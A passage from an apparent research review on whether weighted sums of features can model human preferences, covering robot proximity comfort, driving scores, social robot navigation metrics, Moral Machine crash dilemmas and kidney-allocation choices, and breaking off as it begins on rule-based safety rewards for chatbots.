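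If context changes only a feature's importance, it can reduce the feature's effect to zero but can't reverse it. The participants' written preferences fit this description, since nobody wanted the arm to come closer to a hazard. Most wanted the arm further from a stove when it was hotter, or from a utensil's potential victim when the utensil was sharper. Several described thresholds, such as a distance from the stove beyond which they didn't care where the arm was. One wanted more distance from a hotter stove "except when there's a spatula in hand", so the utensil changed the effect of heat.

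This is weak evidence against reversals, because getting closer to a knife or a hot stove offers no advantage in these tasks, whereas handing someone a cup requires coming closer. A calibrated feature could represent that case mathematically, since the network receives the whole state and can rank near above far in one context and far above near in another. The questions are a bigger obstacle, because someone asked when a robot better "respects" distance may naturally take that to mean staying away.

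Driving offers a stronger test. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a widely used score for automated driving that multiplies penalties for serious violations by a weighted average of sub-scores for progress, comfort and other qualities. They collected 503 pairs of trajectories that this score distinguished only by progress. In each pair, the slower trajectory came from a human driver and the faster one from a library. The annotator preferred the slower trajectory in 304 pairs and the faster one in 199. The score always favours more progress, so it agreed with the annotator in only 40% of these pairs. Reversing its weight on progress would have raised agreement to 60%, the most any fixed weight could achieve.

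A missing feature could also explain these apparent reversals. The sub-scores are coarse. The lane-keeping score, for example, is perfect unless the car stays more than half a metre off centre for more than 2 seconds. Two trajectories with perfect sub-scores may still pass a parked car at different distances. The annotator may have valued progress in every scene but sometimes valued an unmeasured safety margin more. Similarly, a separate feature for delivering the cup could outweigh a constant dislike of closeness. If so, an engineer could keep a single weight on progress or distance and add the missing feature. To identify a true reversal, researchers would have to vary one feature while holding constant everything else that people notice.

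Song and colleagues also trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to judge the scenes. Across all 1,166 test pairs, including pairs that traded progress against lane keeping, it agreed with the annotator 76% of the time, compared with 41% for the standard score. This gap overstates how much understanding context helps, because the researchers had selected pairs that the score was likely to get wrong. Always choosing the human driver's trajectory would have been right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the model. For the lane-keeping pairs, every training label favoured the human driver, so the model may partly have learned to recognise human driving.

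The main author alone labeled the pairs and discarded those that were too ambiguous. *DriveJudge* (2026), which reuses 862 of the pairs, instead describes the labels as GPT-4's with human verification. Either way, the labels can't show how often drivers in general would disagree.

A viewer's preference may depend partly on what they believe about the car. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) showed people pairs of videos in which a car either stayed behind a slow vehicle or overtook it legally and got further in the same time. Preferring the overtaking video requires trusting the car to return to its lane safely. Two people who weigh speed against safety in the same way could therefore choose differently if one trusts the car more, and no feature of the trajectories would predict who chooses which.

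## Ratings of robots moving among people

Engineers usually use measures calculated from recorded paths to judge how well a robot moves among people. Common ones are the smallest distance to a person, the time spent inside people's personal space, the length of the route and the smoothness of the motion. Individually, these measures predict people's ratings of a robot moderately well at best, and some hardly predict them at all. A neural network that takes many of them as inputs predicts the ratings much better, but its developers didn't compare it with a weighted sum of the same inputs.

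### The shape of personal space

Most distance measures come from proxemics, the study of how people use the space around them. In the 1960s the anthropologist Edward Hall described four circular zones around a person: intimate (up to 0.45 m), personal (up to 1.2 m), social (up to about 3.6 m) and public (beyond that). Gao and Huang (2022), in *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, note that Hall mostly studied healthy professionals from the north-eastern United States, and that researchers often treat the edge of personal space as the boundary of comfort. Comfort then changes abruptly at that edge, so a robot counts as intruding at 1.19 m but not at 1.21 m.

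Measured comfort changes gradually. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021), in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, asked 41 people to stand still while a robot drove past them at 0.35 m/s, in front, behind or to one side. Twenty of them met Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 m tall, and the others met an industrial vehicle. The robot's centre passed between 50 and 100 cm from the person's centre, and participants rated their comfort from 1 to 7 after each pass. The researchers fitted the curve

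comfort = 1 + a·(1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

where d is the passing distance in centimetres, a sets the level at which comfort flattens out, and σ sets how quickly it gets there. When Pepper passed in front, a was 6.15 and σ was 41.5. Moving the robot from 50 to 70 cm then adds 1.5 points, and moving it from 70 to 90 cm adds 0.9. Comfort flattens with distance much as perceived risk does with the gap to another car.

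The same two moves add only 0.9 and 0.4 points when the robot is behind the person. Direction and distance therefore interact, although this was statistically significant only for Pepper. Some participants said they could hear the robot behind them and feel the floor vibrate, but couldn't see where it was going.

Three distances per robot are too few to show the exact shape of the curve. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022), 32 people walked past a Pepper robot at nine distances. Average comfort rose from 4.1 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm, and beyond 90 cm another 10 cm made no significant difference. This flattening may partly be because ratings were near the top of the scale. Comfort also depended on the order of the passes. Across the same distances, it averaged 6.2 when the robot was further away than on the previous pass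 and 5.6 when it was closer.

In a second experiment, people were less comfortable when a robot overtook them than when it came towards them, and higher speeds lowered comfort in oncoming passes. Overtaking was worse on the person's right, and oncoming passes were worse on the left. A fault made the robot veer about 15 cm to its left, so it drifted towards the person in both of these cases. This drift, rather than context, may explain why the worse side changed. Adjusting for changes in the closest distance did not alter the result, but a robot heading towards someone may feel worse than one heading away at the same distance.

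Researchers still disagree about the shape of personal space. *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction* reports that people like to keep about 1 m from another person in every direction. *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation* (Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad, 2026) reviews 39 robot experiments and concludes that no single shape fits. Of these, 30 took place in laboratories and 23 varied only one factor. An experiment that varies only distance can't show whether direction, speed or the robot's task changes the effect of distance.

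### A metric learned from ratings

In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) list seven goals for a robot, including safety, comfort and politeness, and let their weights depend on context. A hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor, for example, can be less polite.

In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a score for whole trajectories that takes context into account. They gathered 4,427 trajectories (182 real and 4,245 simulated), in each of which a robot travelled to a target position in an indoor area between 6 and 10 m across. They then created more versions by removing some or all of the walls, which brought the total to 7,472.

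Raters watched overhead videos of the robot's trajectories. Each video came with a randomly generated description of the robot's job, and raters moved a slider from 0 (extremely bad) through 0.5 (fair) to 1 (extremely good). Forty-nine people gave 6,481 scores. Everyone received the same 15 control questions, five of them twice. The researchers excluded people who skipped control questions, contradicted themselves or differed too much from the group, which left 22 raters and 4,402 scored trajectories. This screening favours agreement among the remaining raters, as it did in the study of motorway clips. But it was lenient, because raters could stay if their agreement with their own earlier answers was only 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

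The resulting model, SN26, is a recurrent neural network that processes a trajectory one moment at a time and produces a score at the end. At each moment it receives the robot's position, speed and acceleration, along with many hand-designed measures such as distances to people and objects, collisions, intrusions into personal space and time to collision. It also receives ten numbers describing the context. To get these, the researchers gave each job description to a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked for a percentile from 0 to 100 on questions such as how urgent the job was, how far the robot should stay from people, and how justified it would be to bump into someone.

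On 211 held-out trajectories, SN26 missed the rater's score by 0.16 on average. On the 15 control questions, also held out from training, it missed the raters' average score by only 0.053. Much of the 0.16 error therefore probably comes from disagreement between raters, although 15 questions are a small sample.

The table compares SN26 with hand-made measures on the test trajectories. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only their rank order.

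| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Largest number of people within 0.4 m | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Share of time within 0.4 m of a person | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Collisions with objects | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.12 | 0.31 |
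| Path efficiency | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Total change of heading | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Path efficiency and total change of heading, which measure how directly the robot travelled, had almost no relation to the ratings. The robot's smallest distance to a person had a moderate rank correlation with the ratings but no linear (Pearson) correlation. Ratings that level off with distance would lower the Pearson correlation, but probably not to zero. A few very large distances could reduce it to zero, because extra metres far from anyone hardly affect ratings but strongly affect a fitted line. Raw distance would therefore be almost useless in a linear model, but the same distance capped at a metre or two might be quite useful.

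### Laboratory runs seen from above

In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) asked which computed measures agree with which kinds of rating. They recorded a wheeled robot moving among people in a 4 by 5 m laboratory area. The robot made 24 runs, three with different controller settings in each of eight scenarios, such as passing in a corridor or turning a blind corner. Seventy people watched overhead animations of the runs and rated each for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding people.

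Of the 11 computed measures, the average distance to the closest person and the time spent in Hall's zones agreed with the ratings of unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight. The robot's average speed agreed only with foresight. Smoothness was the hardest to capture. Only the time taken to reach the goal correlated sufficiently with it, although Trepella and colleagues had expected the total change of heading to do so. One possible reason it did not is that a wide turn and a series of small wobbles can add up to the same total angle.

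These results reflect how each run compared with the others in its scenario more than distance itself. Before the analysis, the researchers rescaled each measure so that the best of the three runs in a scenario scored 1. A robot that stayed 0.5 m from people in one scenario could therefore score as well as a robot that stayed 1.5 m away in another, so the study can't provide a weight per metre.

The researchers also grouped the runs twice, once by their ratings and once by the computed measures, and checked whether the groups matched. With all 11 measures, the match was no better than chance (−0.04, where 1 is a perfect match). The best combination, which used five measures, scored 0.54, but they found it by trying all 2,047 combinations on the same 24 runs, so luck may explain part of the improvement.

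Animations show speeds and distances clearly but, as Trepella and colleagues acknowledge, leave out the experience of sharing a room with a robot. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) measured how well outside viewers can judge that experience. Sixty people wearing virtual-reality headsets followed a robot through a warehouse and rated its competence from 1 to 5. Other people then watched a map-like view of the same moments and tried to predict the ratings. Their predictions were exactly right 40% of the time and off by one point on average, even though they earned a bonus for every correct answer. SN26 was also trained on views from above, so it may predict what onlookers think better than what the person beside the robot feels.

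### More inputs, curvature or context?

SN26's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with the ratings, so they account for about 64% of the variation, compared with 17% for the best single measure. But a weighted sum of several measures could do much better than any one of them. If reaching the goal, collisions with objects and the number of people within 0.4 m were uncorrelated, a weighted sum of these three would account for about 46%. They probably overlap, which would lower the figure. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues don't report such a sum. Some of SN26's advantage must come from having more inputs, but how much can't be determined from their comparison.

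The researchers tested SN26's dependence on each group of inputs by removing one group at a time. Removing any one of the groups measuring collisions, intrusion into personal space or reaching the goal raised the average error from 0.160 to about 0.190. Removing context inputs had little effect. The error was 0.162 without urgency and preferred speed, 0.161 without the group containing risk, and 0.165 without the group containing importance. The researchers attribute this partly to inconsistent answers from the language model. However, they never removed all ten context numbers together, and a network without the urgency score may be able to infer urgency from how far the job would justify bumping into someone.

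SN26 learned to score paths differently depending on the robot's job. The researchers ran it on 101 simulated paths past people, at four speeds and with four job descriptions. For a robot fetching a fire extinguisher, it scored every path near zero at the slowest speed and penalised close passes less. For a robot carrying samples of a deadly virus, it penalised the highest speed more and gave wider passes higher scores. In these predictions, the best speed depends on the job, which a single weight on speed cannot express. The researchers did not check the predictions against new ratings.

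The dataset also can't show whether context reverses the effect of distance, because none of the robots had to hand anything to a person. The job descriptions mostly change how much distance matters, as the heat of the stove does in the robot-arm example.

More inputs don't always make predictions more accurate. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) used the virtual warehouse again, where the robot sometimes spun on the spot or headed the wrong way. The best earlier model, a random forest, used the positions of everyone nearby, a map and the follower's facial expressions. It predicted whether people rated the robot's competence as high or low with 81.4% accuracy. The new model reached 83.5% with five features: four describing how the robot turned and moved relative to its goal, and one describing how the follower's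 distance from the robot changed.

The model sorts each feature into a few ranges or typical patterns and learns how likely a high rating is for each combination of the four robot features. It can represent curves and interactions only as finely as those ranges and patterns allow. Diehl and colleagues expected at least one interaction, since a robot that faces its goal should hold its heading while one that faces away should turn. They didn't fit a weighted sum, so we don't know how much that interaction contributes.

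The researchers tested the model as an objective for choosing the robot's movements. In ten scenes where people had rated the robot's competence as low, they replaced its movement with one that the model scored highly, then showed both versions to new viewers. The average rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5. In one of the 20 scenes tested overall, the new movement sent the robot towards a wall because the model had no feature for walls.

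For SN26, a series of models fitted to the same public data could separate the possible explanations:

1. Fit a weighted sum of the hand-made measures, each summarised over the whole trajectory.
2. Let each measure have its own curve. Any improvement on held-out ratings comes from curvature.
3. Let the measures interact with each other.
4. Add the ten context numbers, first as separate terms and then in interaction with the measures.

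If the weighted sum came close to SN26, SN26's additional inputs would explain most of its advantage. Another check would be to shuffle the job descriptions among the test trajectories and score them again with SN26. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the rise in error would show how much SN26 relies on context as a whole. Measuring how much people rely on it would require the same raters to score the same trajectory with different job descriptions.

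### One exponent for everything else

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, went the other way and put every difference between people and situations into one number, ρ. Their model of perceived physical safety is

safety = [ (d − s·v²/2A − D_min) / (D_max − D_min) ]^ρ

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Here d is the distance between person and robot, v is their closing speed, and A is the robot's strongest braking, so v²/2A is its stopping distance. The sign s is positive when the two are getting closer and negative when they are moving apart. D_min and D_max come from proxemics and are 0.46 m and 3.7 m.

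For a very slow robot 2 m away, the fraction in brackets is about 0.48. With ρ = 1 the perceived safety is also 0.48, but with ρ = 0.29 it is 0.81. Taking logarithms gives ln(safety) = ρ·ln(fraction), so between the limits this is a linear model with one feature and a personal weight. Changing ρ affects how steeply perceived safety falls as the robot approaches, but it cannot make a closer robot feel safer.

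Pandey and colleagues fitted ρ to ratings from 61 people in a simulated medical evacuation. Thirty-one played casualties whom the robot carried away, and 30 were bystanders. Each person rated how safe the robot's approach felt in six trials at speeds between 0.3 and 0.75 m/s. The average ρ was 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders, which the researchers interpret as a sign that casualties tolerated closeness better. Yet casualties rated the approach as less safe, at 3.85 out of 5 compared with 4.29. This can happen because the robot had to come right up to the casualties. At such short distances the fraction is close to zero, and only a small exponent can turn it into a fairly high rating.

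ρ combines the effects of a person's role, trust, mood and anything else that influences the ratings, so it can't separate these effects or track how they change. Among casualties, the fitted safety score had a correlation of 0.69 with feeling relaxed and 0.49 with trust in the robot. Casualties' own ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 between the first and second trials, which suggests that repetition made them feel safer. But the model's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.83, and Pandey and colleagues conclude from this that repetition made casualties feel less safe.

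### Fixed zones as a reward

Some designers still build Hall's zones into a robot's reward function. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) surrounds each simulated pedestrian with a circular field made of four bell curves. The curves are centred at 0, 0.45, 1.00 and 2.60 m, with weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The robot earns a reward when the total field around it falls and a penalty when it rises. This rule does not take into account the robot's job or the direction the pedestrian is facing.

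In a simulated corridor, this reward raised one robot's average closest distance from 0.16 to 0.67 m, and the robot reached its goal no less often. The robot learned to keep its distance, which is what the reward measures, but this doesn't show that people would feel more comfortable. The researchers also tried a penalty that depended on each pedestrian's direction of motion. They chose the circle because robots trained with it generally kept further from people and moved more smoothly, probably due to a steadier learning signal. They left a study of human preferences to future work.

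## Moral choices about crashes and kidneys

Researchers who study moral choices have compared flexible models with a weighted sum of the same features, which the developers of the large networks for motorway risk and robot navigation did not do. They studied decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash and which of two patients should receive a kidney. In both cases, the weighted sum predicted choices almost as well as the best flexible model. But its predictions were badly wrong for some kinds of crash, and many people describe choosing between patients in ways that don't resemble a weighted sum.

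### Whom the car should spare

The Moral Machine is a website that shows people a driverless car about to hit one of two groups and asks which group it should spare. It collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analysed the 15.2 million decisions in which the car was empty and both groups were pedestrians. The groups were drawn from 20 kinds of character, including doctors, children, criminals, dogs and cats. One group was in the car's path, so the car had to swerve to spare it. In some dilemmas, one group was crossing legally and the other illegally, and in the rest there was no crossing signal.

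The linear model gives each group a value:

value = u1·n1 + … + u20·n20 − a·(sparing the group requires swerving) − b·(the group is crossing illegally)

where n is the number of characters of each kind, u is the weight for that kind, and each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The logistic rule turns the difference between the two values into a probability. The model has 22 weights, which are the same for everyone.

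The researchers compared it with a neural network that received the same information and had over 3,000 weights. They trained both on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested them on the rest.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swerving and crossing only | 0.630 |
| Characters only | 0.719 |
| Characters, swerving and crossing (22 weights) | 0.756 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Majority answer to each dilemma | 0.804 |

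The last row is a generous upper bound because the researchers computed it on the same answers it had to predict. If only one person answered a dilemma, the majority answer is that person's own, so it is always right. The true noise ceiling must therefore be between 0.768 and 0.804. The linear model achieves 96% of the network's improvement over a coin toss and 84% of the upper bound's.

The linear model also needed far less data. It beat the network on small samples, and the network overtook it only as the samples grew. Many comfort studies have a few hundred ratings, and with that few, comparing the linear model to a network would probably not have shown that the linear model was missing anything.

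### Finding what the weighted sum missed

Although the gap was only 1.2 percentage points, the linear model's errors were large in certain dilemmas. In one, the car was heading for a person who was crossing illegally, and could swerve into an animal that was crossing legally. Only 30% of the 2,541 people who answered let the car hit the person. The network predicted 27%, but the linear model predicted 70%. Its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a human and an animal, whereas for most people, being human outweighed both.

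Agrawal and colleagues found such errors by comparing the linear model with the network instead of with people's answers. They call this method scientific regret minimization. The reason for it is that a model's average squared error has two parts:

average (answer − model)² = average (truth − model)² + noise

In a large dataset, the biggest errors may mostly reflect noise in the data. The linear model's biggest error was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people let the car kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, 11% to 26% of people did so. With 649 answers, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so the data for this dilemma are probably faulty. A researcher who took them at face value would have tried to explain why people preferred the animals in this case.

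The network's predictions are less sensitive to such oddities because they draw on millions of other answers. Where the network and the linear model disagree, the linear model has probably missed a predictable pattern. This inference holds only if the network's errors are small compared with the noise. The researchers assumed this condition was met once the network predicted better than the linear model.

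They improved the linear model in four rounds:

1. They added six features for the type of choice, such as humans against animals, old against young, or more characters against fewer. Accuracy rose to 0.760.
2. They added finer types, such as pregnant women or doctors against other people, which raised it to 0.764.
3. They combined these types with the crossing signal and the car's position, two at a time. Accuracy stayed at 0.764, though another measure of fit improved.
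4. They added three-way combinations, and accuracy reached 0.768, the same as the network's.

Searching through combinations of features automatically worked less well. The researchers started with every pair and triple of the original features and discarded those with no clear effect. This left 181 features, and the model's accuracy was 0.758. Pairs and triples of characters can't express whether a dilemma sets humans against animals, because that depends on everyone in both groups.

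The final model is still a weighted sum, but it has 211 weights, and the researchers chose most of its features after looking at the judgments. Many of these features describe the two groups together, so the value of sparing one group depends on who is in the other. A planner could not score an outcome with this model without knowing the alternative.

The new features also changed the meaning of the old weights. In the final model, the preference for humans is captured by the feature for humans against animals, which has a weight of 1.034. The separate weights for a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) are almost equal, so on their own they no longer show how much more people value humans.

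### Three follow-up experiments

The later rounds suggested several effects. The researchers registered predictions about three of them, then tested those predictions on about 2,000 new participants.

The first concerned criminals, because the improved model overestimated how often people would save a criminal instead of an animal from being hit. The researchers therefore gave criminals a separate feature. In the experiment, participants chose between a dog and either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal less often than the others in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanisation, meaning that people deny criminals the protection they give other humans over animals. But a plain weighted sum with a low weight for criminals would predict the same result. To tell these explanations apart,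 an experiment would have to test whether being a criminal counts against someone more when the alternative is a dog than when it is another person.

The second effect is a clearer interaction. Suppose the choice is between a girl and an old woman, and a younger woman then joins each side. In the original weighted sum, the two additions cancel out. They nearly did in the Moral Machine data when the girl was crossing legally in the car's path: 89% of people saved her when she was alone, and 87% did when the woman was with her. When the girl was crossing illegally, adding the women lowered the share from 66% to 53%. The researchers suggest that people excuse children who don't know better but not the adults with them.

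In the follow-up experiment, three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, but so was one of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference. According to the paper's text, participants penalised children less when no adult was with them, but the labels in its results table indicate the opposite. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the original data are better evidence for the effect than the follow-up experiment.

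The third effect concerned choices between a man and a woman, or between a large person and an athlete, when there was no crossing signal. A weighted sum penalises neither side without a signal, so its score is midway between its scores for legal and illegal crossing. People's choices were also about midway when the car was heading for the woman or the athlete, whom people tended to favour. When it was heading for a man, 14% spared him, well below the midpoint of 25%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people give the benefit of the doubt only to those they already favour.

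Part of this gap may come from the logistic curve, which the linear model already includes. When a probability is low, raising the score changes it more than lowering the score by the same amount does. The probability at the midpoint between two scores is therefore lower than the average of their probabilities. If the crossing signal moves the score by 1 in either direction, this accounts for about 4 of the 11 points, and the rest would still require an interaction.

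### Kidney choices, one person at a time

The Moral Machine models have one set of weights for everyone, so disagreement between people limits their accuracy. Studies of kidney allocation avoid this problem by fitting a separate model to each person. The data come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks.

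In the first study, the features were the patient's number of child dependents, expected gain in life, daily alcoholic drinks and past serious crimes. In the second, they were elderly dependents, expected gain in life, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. Cousins and colleagues fitted models to the answers of 15 people from the first study and 40 from the second, who gave more than 300 answers each on average. They also tested the models on five simulated decision-makers that followed rules people had described in interviews. The table gives the average accuracy on held-out answers.

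| Model | Study 1 | Study 2 | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (linear) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Two-stage rules | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Each person gave only a few hundred answers. The two-stage model of Cousins and colleagues can learn thresholds from that little data, so it is a better test of the linear model than the neural network is.

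The model first edits each feature, converting its value into points with a learned rule. The rule can be a line, a curve or a step, as long as more of the feature never switches from helping a patient to hurting them. It can also depend on the value of one other feature, called the context feature. The model then adds up each patient's points and compares the totals, so it is additive apart from the context feature. The logistic model is the special case in which every rule is a straight line. The extra flexibility raised accuracy on real people's choices by at most one percentage point.

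For some people, however, the learned rules were far from linear. For participant P4, it mattered a lot whether a patient had any dependents, but a second dependent made little difference. The expected gain in lifespan mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's held-out choices and the logistic model 76%. The logistic model correctly showed that dependents and alcohol mattered most and crimes hardly at all, but it could not represent the threshold at one dependent or the interaction between dependents and lifespan gained.

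A threshold reduces accuracy so little partly because of how the questions were designed. Each feature in the first study had only three levels, and the researchers chose most of the values at random. As a result, only two pairs in nine compared a patient with one dependent to a patient with two, which is the only comparison where a threshold and a straight line give different answers about dependents. Even then, another feature often decides the choice. The three levels also make P4's rule uncertain, because a smooth curve that levels off would look much like a step.

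### Thresholds, tallies and deciding features

Interviews provide more direct evidence of how people choose. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the US public to explain their decisions about pairs of kidney patients. Half used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one explained that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

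When different features favoured different patients, some participants decided by the single feature they cared about most. Others gave each patient a point for every advantage, which psychologists call tallying. Some also made the importance of one feature depend on another, for example by counting dependents only if they were young.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are hard to justify for such decisions. This is separate from whether a model can predict the choices, which varies from rule to rule.

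A linear model can predict every choice even when a person decides by the most important feature that differs and never adds anything up. Suppose a person chooses the patient with more dependents, looks at alcohol only if dependents are equal, then at crimes, and finally at life gained. With three levels per feature, a weighted sum with weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 gives the same choice every time. The largest possible advantage on the last three features is 2 × (9 + 3 + 1) = 26, which can't outweigh a one-level difference in dependents, worth 27.

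Representing a threshold on a single feature requires an additive model, and representing a tendency to ignore small differences is harder. One interviewee disregarded a two-year difference in waiting time. Someone who always did so would treat waits of three and five years as equal, and five and seven as equal, but might still care about the difference between three and seven. No model that gives each patient a score, including the two-stage model, can reproduce this pattern.

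Tallying causes a similar problem. Take three patients whose levels on three features are (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 1), where higher is better. The first beats the second on two features, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because no patient beats both of the others. The two-stage model predicted four of the five simulated decision-makers better than the logistic model and the neural network did. The cycle probably explains the exception, which chose by tallying alone.

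The interviews are limited evidence because people's explanations may not match how they decide, and some participants confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants descriptions of five strategies, many chose assigning weights and adding them up as the closest to their own, though they couldn't give exact weights.

Some judgments that seem to depend on context may also fit an ordinary weighted sum. One participant said they gave waiting time more weight in one pair of patients because the two were more alike in other ways. But even with fixed weights, waiting time has more influence on the result when the other differences are small.

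### The same person on different days

Boerstler and colleagues repeated six pairs of patients in every session and found that people don't always give the same answer to the same pair. For the three controversial pairs in the second study, participants gave their more common answer 86% to 88% of the time, compared with over 99% for the uncontroversial ones. The averages over all six pairs were 96% in the first study and 93% in the second. A model that predicts one fixed answer per person and pair can't exceed those figures on these pairs. The repeated pairs were not typical, so the figures are only a rough guide to the noise ceiling on other pairs. Still, they suggest that a model with an accuracy of 0.90 has little room to improve.

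Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They changed their minds most often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as expected under the logistic rule. Unfortunately, answers to these close calls are the least reliable but also the most informative about a person's weights.

To see how much this affects fitted preferences, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and counted how often two models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. They did the same for a simulated person who always followed a strict order of features, like the one above. The table gives the average agreement between logistic models.

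| Models compared | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, all sessions | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Perfectly consistent rule, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |

Even when the simulated person followed a consistent rule, the resulting models disagreed on about one pair in ten, because 60 answers are too few to determine the weights precisely. Real people's models disagreed on about one pair in six. The researchers take the difference as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. Random wavering on close calls could also explain it, since the simulated person never wavered and a real person who did would produce models that varied more, even with constant weights.

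On these figures, people agree with their earlier selves only five percentage points more than with other people, but this comparison understates how consistent they are. The models of different people used all of each person's answers, so they were more precise than the models of single sessions.

Forcing a choice can also exaggerate a preference. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let some participants flip a coin to decide who received a kidney. When the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker. Most of those who could flip a coin preferred to do so. A model fitted to the forced choices would correctly predict more forced choices, but a hospital that followed it would always give the kidney to the lighter drinker.

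McElfresh and colleagues also tested whether the logistic rule itself was at fault. They kept a linear score for each patient but assumed that people have a threshold for indecision and sometimes choose at random when they are undecided but have to answer. For a typical participant, two such models gave the held-out forced choices an average probability of about 63%, compared with 58% for the logistic model. The advantage may have another cause, because the researchers limited the size of the weights and both better models count the difference in scores twice, which lets them represent more decisive people within that limit.

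### When the process matters

A linear model predicts choices between patients like those in the surveys about as well as anything available. Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for uses such as online recommendations. But they argue that a model should follow people's reasoning in areas such as healthcare and sentencing, where people expect a justification for decisions. Choices like who gets a kidney also have no correct answer to check the model against, so people can only judge the model by examining how it decides. One interviewee worried that an AI would not share their "thought process" and might set different priorities.

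A model that gets the process wrong can also lead to wrong decisions outside the range of the survey. Suppose a person gives one point to a patient who has any dependents, however many there are. The best straight line through zero, one and two dependents rises by half a point per dependent, and it is never wrong by more than a third of a point in that range. But it scores a patient with six dependents 2.5 points above a patient with one, although the person considers them equal. That gap could easily outweigh a large difference in how long the patients would live.

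The form of the model also matters when a linear score becomes the objective for a whole system. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 people to compare the overall results of heart transplant policies, such as years of life gained per donor and survival on the waiting list. They fitted linear weights to each person's answers, about 40 on average, and tested the weights on ten more questions.

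For the 13 people who also explained their choices in writing, the linear models predicted 82.3% of the 130 test answers. The best of several methods based on language models, which received both the answers and the explanations, predicted 79.2%, or four fewer answers. The result supports the weighted sum as a predictor, but it can't rule out modest curves or interactions that the language models also missed.

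The researchers then averaged everyone's weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the weighted score. In a simulation based on US patient records from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for the existing system. It also more than doubled the years of life gained per donor, but the average distance a heart travelled rose from 610 to 731 miles. The longer distances barely lowered the score because travel distance had an average weight of only 0.04. The 95% figure measures how well the policy maximises the weighted score, so it cannot be used to tell whether people object more strongly to each extra mile as distances grow.

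## Safety ratings of language model answers

Someone has to judge whether a language model's answer is insulting or harmful before a linear model can weight those properties, whereas a researcher can directly record a fact such as a kidney patient's number of dependents. In most recent systems, another language model makes these judgments. A weighted sum of these judgments can closely reproduce a company's written safety policy, but it predicts people's own preferences less well. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that a few dozen readable features captured about two thirds of an unrestricted model's improvement over chance.

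### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI used a weighted sum to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse requests, as Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a network that scores answers after training on people's comparisons. OpenAI's existing reward model scored only helpfulness, so the researchers added a second score for safety:

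total reward = helpfulness score + w1·φ1 + … + wN·φN

They built the safety score in six steps:

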